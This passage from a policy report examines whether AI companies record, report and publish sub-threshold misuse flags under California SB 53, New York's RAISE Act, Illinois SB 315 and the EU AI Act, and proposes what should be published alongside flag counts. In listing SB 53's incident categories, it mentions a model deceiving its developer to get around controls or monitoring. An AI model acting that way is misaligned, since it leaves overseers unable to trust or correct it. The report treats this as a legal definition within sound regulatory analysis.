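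The new American laws offer only part of this protection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the agency that receives them can share them with other parts of government. The state's whistleblower protections cover certain safety staff who disclose a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An employee who reported that a classifier had missed one person planning a poisoning might not be protected.

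### Is it safer not to know?

A flag can become evidence against the company that recorded it. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend heavily on what OpenAI knew in June 2025. If it had never flagged the shooter's account, the families would probably have a weaker case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to record fewer sub-threshold flags, delete them sooner and avoid any study that could show its thresholds were too high.

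Reporting deadlines can add to this incentive. California's begins when a company discovers an incident. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A company that never investigates its weaker signals may never learn enough for the deadline to begin.

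Ignorance doesn't necessarily protect a company, because negligence law generally considers what it should have known as well as what it did know. A jury may be more forgiving of a company that reviewed a flag and made a reasonable mistake than of one that chose not to look. Prosecutors used the results of U.S. Bank's below-the-line tests against it even though the bank had stopped running them. A company that deletes relevant records when it expects a lawsuit can also face penalties.

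No court is known to have decided whether an AI company is liable for ignoring flags that nobody reviewed, so a company can't be sure whether recording weak signals carries more legal risk than not recording them. Recording them is better for the public, because a company can't learn from signals it doesn't record, and leaving them unrecorded doesn't reduce the danger to the people its users might harm.

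Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting a company's analysis but not the underlying evidence. A 2005 law already does something like this for American hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to specialist patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court, though they can still use the patient's medical records. An AI company could get similar protection for a study of its thresholds, while victims' families could still obtain the attacker's chats. But a company could then learn from such a study that its thresholds were dangerously high, do nothing, and keep the findings out of court. To prevent this, lawmakers could make the protection depend on the company sharing its findings with a regulator.

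### What the law requires companies to report

None of the main AI incident laws clearly requires companies to report sub-threshold flags. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
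- a "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur without harming anyone, and it concerns the model's behavior, not the user's. A blocked attempt to make a weapon would not count, even if only the final safeguard stopped it.

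The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have counted either. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The shooting had fewer than 50 victims, and the published allegations don't describe any of that conduct.

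California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident in response to opposition, limiting some categories to cases that actually caused harm, according to the committee's analysis. Three months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended a system for reporting adverse events so that the state could monitor AI's effects after release. SB 53 created a reporting system, but it will receive very little early information about misuse.

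The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident, lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and gives victims no new right to sue. Illinois requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized", so the Illinois law, SB 315, probably has the same gap. SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028, which could let outsiders examine how a company handles weaker signals.

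| Law | What companies must report | Usual deadline | Sub-threshold flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not covered |

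The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats near misses as a possible reason for a company to reassess its safety framework. It also requires companies to monitor their models after release. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the code specifies no method for analysing the data, so a company could examine its sub-threshold flags closely or ignore them.

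Some researchers want companies to report all near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that this would put a heavier burden on both companies and the authorities, especially if people have to review each report. It would be unworkable for sub-threshold flags. A company that escalated 5.5% of its traffic for a second check, as Anthropic did in its test, would have to report 5.5 million of every 100 million exchanges, most of them harmless private conversations. A better rule would require individual reports only when an important safeguard failed, and totals for everything else.

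### What companies promise

Companies' own safety frameworks, the public documents that describe how they will manage the most serious risks from their models, could go further than the law. In a 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. Of the 11 developers' frameworks they examined, seven explicitly described monitoring users, six described monitoring the model's outputs, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents.

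The frameworks don't cover everything companies do. The review found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, for example, although Anthropic has published detailed reports about users it caught and banned. But a company that hasn't promised to continue a practice can stop it without telling anyone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and looking for such risks is one of the better uses for unusual flags. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept them. A framework that combined the best existing practice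 on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another's practices.

The law may encourage this vagueness. If a large developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million. A company that promises to publish its flag counts every six months therefore takes on a legal risk that a company that makes no such promise avoids. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish the same figures.

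### What to publish beside the count

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents combines three things:

recorded events = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events recorded

If a chatbot has 25% more conversations and misuse attempts per conversation rise by 20%, total attempts rise by 50% (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5). If the company also records half as large a share of those attempts as before, the count falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

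To interpret a published count, outsiders therefore need to know how much people used the chatbot, which version of the classifier the company ran, whether it moved any thresholds, and how much misuse it found by reviewing unflagged conversations at random. Here is an invented example of such a report:

| | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold flags | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Conversations | 60 million | 75 million |
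| Flags per 1,000 conversations | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Classifier in use | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| Flags per 1,000 using version 4 throughout | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Change in recording threshold | None | None |
| Serious attempts found in 400,000 random reviews of unflagged conversations | 12 | 36 |

Flags fell by 25%, or by 40% per conversation, but most of the change came from the new classifier. Version 4 would have shown a fall of only 5%. The random reviews suggest that the company missed about 1,800 serious attempts in the first half of the year and about 6,750 in the second. Its safeguards were probably getting worse, even though it could truthfully announce a fall in flags.

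The company should also publish how many responses it blocked and how many accounts it banned, because a change in either can move cases into or out of the sub-threshold group. It should break its figures down by type of misuse and severity, so that a fall in minor fraud can't hide a rise in attempts to make weapons. Without these details, a total is as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of police referrals.

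Publishing the exact threshold could help attackers stay just below it, so the company can publish the date and effect of each change instead. In the example, it could announce that version 5 flagged 37% fewer of the same July–December conversations than version 4. An independent auditor could check the exact settings in private.
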